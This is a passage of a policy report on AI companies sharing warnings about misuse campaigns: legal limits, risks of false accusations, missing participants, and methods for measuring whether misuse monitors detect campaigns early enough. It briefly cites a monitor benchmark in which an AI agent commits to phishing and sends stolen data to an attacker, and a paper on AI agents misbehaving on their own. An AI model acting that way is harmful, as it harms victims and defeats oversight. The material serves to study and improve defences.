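Companies also share warnings outside the forum. A tip from OpenAI about a returning operator led Anthropic to the political tweets from Kenya. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and authorities. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes publishing threat indicators on GitHub, where any company can use them. Operators can read them too, so public sharing works best for an operation that has already ended.

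In September the NSA, CISA and FBI urged the industry to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, a much wider group than the forum's six members. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to form a new body by early 2027, but its purpose is to set safety standards.

### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or organise a boycott, but exchanging technical warnings is probably legal in the United States. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that competition law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing cybersecurity information, and Congress added legal protection in 2015. But Just Security argues that the 2015 law does not cover current AI risks. In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general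 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made company lawyers more cautious.

Companies that share warnings risk being sued. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a private suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The suit gives lawyers another reason to worry about meetings between rivals, although it isn't about sharing warnings.

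The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks. These risks include distillation by Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean entities and help with biological or cyber weapons. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security purposes. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

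The bill's protection for sharing would not cover boycotts. Two companies could compare evidence about an operator, but agreeing to ban it together would be riskier than each deciding separately. Ordinary fraud would probably fall outside the bill's list of risks.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit AI development or releases if they notified the Department of Justice first. Much of the recent opposition is to such coordinated slowdowns. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass a narrow exemption as part of the annual defence bill. A law that covered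 only warnings would avoid much of this dispute.

Official guidance is the main alternative to an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts considered coordinated slowdowns, and most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Just Security, whose contributors helped shape the bill, objects that official opinions often take months. That would be too slow for a single warning, but a forum could ask once for an opinion on its standing rules. Its stronger objection is that guidance from federal agencies does not stop private lawsuits.

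### Excluding rivals

A group of large companies could misuse warnings against smaller competitors. The group might label an ordinary customer a distiller, or keep newcomers out and then advertise its own services as safer. Urwin (2026) worries in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* that such alliances will increase a few companies' advantage to the detriment of everyone else. The conflict of interest is worse in distillation cases because the suspect is often a competitor.

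A forum can reduce this risk by publishing its membership criteria and admitting any company that meets them. Members should keep prices, product plans and lists of ordinary customers out of the exchange. An outside auditor could check a sample of warnings to see whether members accuse rivals on weaker evidence than they require for others.

### Privacy law

The US Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider may disclose its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's rights or property, but the think tank CNAS considers it unsettled whether that covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants official guidance that companies may share non-content signals, among which it counts network details, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Treating hashed prompts as non-content is debatable, since anyone who can guess a prompt can confirm it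 from the hash.

In the European Union, a hashed email address is still personal data if the recipient can match it to a person. A company therefore needs a legal basis for sharing it and should delete it when it is no longer needed. Companies can avoid much of the burden of these obligations by describing the method of misuse instead of naming accounts, and the description usually stays useful for longer.

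### When a false accusation spreads

Suppose a company shares warnings about 1,000 accounts and is right about 900 of them. If five other companies ban every match automatically, each of the 100 innocent customers could lose access to six services because of one mistake, and might never find out which company made it.

Repetition can also look like confirmation. If company A warns B, and B bans the customer and tells C, C seems to have two sources. But if A's warning had a 60% chance of being right and B added no evidence of its own, that chance is still 60%.

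Each warning should therefore name the company that first raised it, describe the evidence and have an expiry date. The recipient should check its own records for supporting evidence before acting. If the first company reverses its decision, it should tell everyone who received the warning. This could be a lot of work. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and it would have had to send a correction for every one it had shared.

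Sharing can also prevent mistakes. In the invoice example, the provider recognised two groups as software makers. If the host had suspected one of those companies, the provider's answer could have cleared it.

### Lessons from child safety

Technology companies already share warnings about people who sexually abuse children. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a programme called Lantern to do this in November 2023. Participants share email addresses, usernames, keywords, web addresses and hashes of known abuse images. The Tech Coalition describes these signals as clues for further investigation, not proof, and each company decides how to respond under its own rules.

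During Lantern's trial, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses that it had removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Meta investigated activity linked to those addresses and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Pages and Instagram accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, participants acted against more than 100,000 accounts in 2024 with the help of Lantern's signals.

The Mega case is encouraging for AI companies because the warning went from a smaller platform to a much larger one, and because Meta found far more by investigating than it would have from a simple match. The offenders may have been using both services all along, so the case doesn't show that they practised on Mega first.

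Lantern's totals count the actions companies took but don't show how many were mistakes. In a serious mistake outside Lantern, which The New York Times reported in 2022, Google closed a father's account over photos of his son that he had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. If other companies had banned him because of Google's decision, he would have had to persuade each one separately.

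AI companies should expect more disputed cases than Lantern has. Known child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, and a matching hash points to the same image. But the same prompt template could come from a criminal, a researcher or a class of students.

### Who is missing

The forum connects companies that already watch their most capable models closely. Three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also host open-weight models, so they might notice a pilot that uses one of those models. Most low-scrutiny platforms are not members. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and all the startups are also absent. The US agencies say SpaceXAI's Grok is among the models that Chinese companies have distilled.

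| Who is absent | Why it might stay out | What might bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| Small hosts | Few security staff and little money for lawyers | Free detection tools, a simple way to send a question, and legal protection |
| Routing services | They earn money from traffic and have little reason to turn it away | Model providers could make cooperation a condition of access |
| Resellers | Their customers pay them to get around the providers' controls | Permission to operate legally in return for checking customers, or a court order |
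| Foreign laboratories | Some are themselves accused of distillation, and governments may object | A narrow exchange about fraud or biological weapons through a neutral body |
| People running models locally | No company receives their requests | Nothing, though toolmakers and victims may report traces |

Routing services may be the easiest to bring in. CNAS recommends inviting companies such as OpenRouter, whose businesses depend on American models and which can connect a customer's requests across several providers. SpaceXAI would also be easy to add, since it has its own models to protect.

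Small hosts matter more for catching pilots, but they have less to gain from reporting them. A host that reports a pilot does the work and may lose a paying customer, while most of the benefit goes to the frontier provider. The provider could pay for the host's monitoring or send useful warnings in return. The provider would also have to answer the host's questions promptly, because a host that never hears back will probably stop asking.

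Unauthorised resellers are unlikely to cooperate. CNAS found that one Chinese relay company, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Some resellers might accept customer checks in exchange for legal access, but this would not be possible for those whose customers are in countries where the provider does not offer its models.

A European developer could join on much the same terms as an American one, but American companies would hesitate to tell Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek or Moonshot how they detect distillation. Chinese laboratories also have reasons to stop criminals from using their models, so the companies could begin by asking each other about a specific fraud, which would reveal little about how either side detects misuse.

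## Testing whether warnings come early enough

A warning is useful only if the provider has time to act on it. Lead time is the date of the harmful use on the frontier model minus the date the provider could first act on the warning, so a negative lead time means the warning came too late.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the operator in the invoice fraud example began the pilot on day 0 and planned to send the first fraudulent messages, written with the frontier model, on day 24.

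| Day | What happens | Days used | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot begins at the small host | – | 24 |
| 14 | The host's monitor raises an alert | 14 for detection | 10 |
| 17 | The host's reviewers conclude that it is probably fraud | 3 for review | 7 |
| 19 | The frontier provider receives a description it can search for | 2 for sharing | 5 |
| 23 | The provider has checked the matches and blocked the accounts | 4 for response | 1 |

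The lead time is five days, and the response takes four. If the host's review had taken eight days instead of three, the warning would have arrived on the day of the fraud. Halving the detection time would save a week, which is more than the host could save by skipping review and sending the warning instantly. But the monitor would then have to raise the alert with half as much evidence, which usually means more false alarms.

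A provider should count missed campaigns when it reports lead times. If it had five days' warning of four campaigns and no warning of six others, an average of five days would describe only the first four. It is clearer to report that four of the ten campaigns came with enough warning to respond.

The measured lead time also depends on which event the warning is compared with. *PhishLumos* (2025), which tests a system for finding phishing websites, reports that the system wrote detection rules a median of 192.8 hours, or about eight days, before experts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency centre, verified the sites. Some victims may still have visited the sites before either the system or the experts noticed them.

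A flag can also come too early. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls within a "harm window". The window opens when an AI agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 gets no credit because the agent has done nothing wrong yet, and a flag at message 71 is too late.

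Some of the 17 monitor setups tested were good at telling harmful transcripts from innocent ones, but all of them were poor at flagging split tasks at the right time. The benchmark covers only single transcripts, so it can't measure how well a provider would time a warning about a campaign spread over many accounts.

### The timing of the MiniMax case

The best-documented case of early detection is the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February 2026. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax also moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

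Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, when the company detected it or which models were involved. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists release dates of 5 February for Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 February for MiniMax M2.5. If these were the two models, MiniMax switched to the new Claude only about a week before releasing M2.5. That would have left little time to train M2.5 on the new Claude's answers, so MiniMax may have wanted them for a later model. Anthropic could also have meant an earlier pair of models.

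Whether the warning was early depends on which harm is counted. It came before the release of a model trained on Claude's answers, but after MiniMax had started collecting them. The lead time for misuse of Claude, the frontier model in this case, was therefore negative. There was also no pilot on a less watched platform, so the case doesn't show that a warning from such a platform could have reached Anthropic in time.

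Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended it. According to Anthropic, most of the campaign's distillation traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending, and Xiaomi may have used the trial to gather developers' requests to replay through Claude. The trial was public before the replays began, but it would have been a poor warning by itself because free trials are common.

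### Planting mock campaigns

Trusted testers can measure lead time by running a fake campaign on the live service without telling the reviewers. They might begin with invented invoices at a small host and move to the frontier model on a set date. Because they know when each stage started and which accounts are theirs, they can measure what the monitors missed and how long detection took.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a similar test of seven social media platforms by a NATO-accredited research centre. The centre published 126 posts from 28 accounts it had created, and spent €252 on fake followers, likes, views, shares and comments. It kept the posts non-political to limit the harm. The purchased activity came from 30,011 accounts.

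Five weeks after the purchases, the platforms had removed an unweighted average of 50.4% of these accounts, with rates on the seven platforms ranging from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte. VKontakte removed the accounts but left their fake engagement in place, so its high removal rate did not mean it had undone the manipulation.

TikTok removed fake activity from posts reported to it directly but left similar activity on other posts. A test should therefore measure what a company finds before it receives any reports.

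The main weakness of planted campaigns is that testers can only try methods they know. Brown and colleagues planted their attacks in recorded traffic, which is safer than using a live service, but one program generated them all. A monitor could do well against that program and still miss a patient operator who works differently.

Realistic tests also take time, so a provider may run only a few. If its monitors caught 14 of 20 planted campaigns, their true recall against such campaigns could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

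### Replaying old records

A provider can also run its monitor over the old records of a known campaign one day at a time, using only the information it had on each day. It can then compare the date of the first alert with the date of the harm.

A replay of past activity can easily use information the provider didn't have at the time. If analysts identified a campaign's fixed prompt in June, the replay must not search for that prompt when testing days in May. Lists of banned accounts, links between accounts and the baseline of normal use must also be as they stood on the day being tested. The provider should fix its thresholds before choosing the campaigns, and should also replay periods without known misuse to count the false alarms the same settings would have raised.

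Even a careful replay can include only campaigns that somebody eventually found, and the provider may have deleted the early records. A replay also can't show how the operator would have reacted to the new monitor. Someone who lost an account on day 10 might have changed methods on day 11.

The date of the first harmful use may be wrong. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misbehave on their own, says that an independent dataset from the research organisation Transluce moved the earliest known activity of such agents from May to March, and possibly to the previous November. Measured against the May date, an alert in April would have seemed a month early, although it came at least a month after the activity began. The paper also says that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. Neither case involved a campaign by users, but a provider investigating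 one could make the same mistakes.

### Comparing independent ways of finding campaigns

A provider can use capture–recapture to estimate how many campaigns it missed, by comparing the results of two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists use the method to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that in one year a provider's statistical monitors find 40 campaigns and tips from outsiders reveal 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The monitors found 12 of the 30 campaigns in the tips, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all campaigns, the total is

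40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The provider knows about 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 campaigns, so it missed an estimated 42. This estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. A standard small-sample correction gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129.

The calculation assumes that a campaign the monitors miss is just as likely to produce a tip as one they find. In practice, a less conspicuous campaign may be both harder for the monitors to find and less likely to produce a tip. This made-up example produces the same three counts from 200 campaigns.

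| | Campaigns | Found by monitors | Found by tips | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Quiet | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, but the provider has missed 142 campaigns instead of 42. Campaigns that neither method could find would raise the true total further without changing the counts.

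Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem, counting AI agents' actions from incomplete logs, and checked the estimates against the known true number. Two logs lost records in the same outages, and the 95% interval for an estimate based on them alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, the state in which the agents had left the system, raised this to 269 runs.

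The 277 runs all used one test system and exclude 23 that failed checks on the experiment, mostly because of timing problems. But the comparison shows why two classifiers that read the same prompts are a poor pair for capture–recapture. Reports from fraud victims are more useful as the second source because they don't depend on the provider's records. Theodoro also found that a badly wrong estimate could look normal, so a provider has to examine how its sources work to judge whether they miss the same cases.

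Other problems make the estimate too high. If reviewers fail to match three of the 12 shared cases, the overlap falls to nine and the estimated total rises to 133. If the monitors stop a campaign before any victim notices it, nobody sends a tip, which also reduces the overlap.

For the 12 campaigns on both lists, the provider can also check which source found each one first and by how many days. It should leave out tips that resulted from its own warnings to other companies, since those are not independent discoveries.

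### What a study of 832 banned accounts can show

Threat reports describe real operators, but mostly those a company caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

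The 13,873 recorded observations covered 482 techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Those 54 had higher risk scores on average. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the threat the operator poses, how much Claude contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential damage.

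The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but it could account for the whole increase.

| | Low-risk accounts found | Higher-risk accounts found | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 33% |
| Second half | 200 (20%) | 250 (25%) | 56% |

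In this example, operators have not changed, but Anthropic has become better at finding the dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues also saw more requests for work inside victims' networks, which is evidence of a real change, but improved monitoring might also explain the increase. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the behaviour of the highest-risk accounts, so a later sample may contain more such accounts for that reason alone.

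The researchers also chose only banned accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample of those Anthropic banned. This selection would tend to exclude short pilots and operators who used each account only briefly. Undetected users may be even more careful, or may do their most revealing work on another company's model. The researchers don't report how long the accounts had been active before Anthropic found them, so the study can't be used to calculate lead times.

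Case reports are even more selective. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Combining many companies' reports doesn't remove this selection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. It also counts a large campaign and a small incident as one record each.

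### What providers publish about their monitoring

No major AI provider appears to publish the false positive rate of its misuse monitoring, how long campaigns run before it detects them, or an outside audit of how well it detects coordinated accounts. OpenAI's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but it gives no error rate. The section describes checks on reviewers' work and a 42% improvement in an internal test score for OpenAI's moderation model.

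According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the accompanying data include median times to take action, in hours. A quick response to a report doesn't show how long the misuse had been going on before someone reported it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, so it would provide little information about campaigns that use the API.

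Anthropic's count of reversed bans is the closest thing to an error figure, but it doesn't give the rate of wrongful bans or show how quickly Anthropic found the accounts that did break its rules.

Social media companies publish somewhat more. TikTok (2025) reports that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in a period when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. If that means 99.2% of the removals were correct, about 220,000 were mistakes, and the figure does not measure how much harmful content TikTok missed.

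The EU's required audits of ChatGPT may not cover this kind of monitoring. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI must undergo annual independent audits and has until January 2027 to comply with the rules. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* reports that the new obligations apply to ChatGPT's search function. An auditor could therefore examine search thoroughly without testing whether OpenAI can detect a campaign spread across API accounts.
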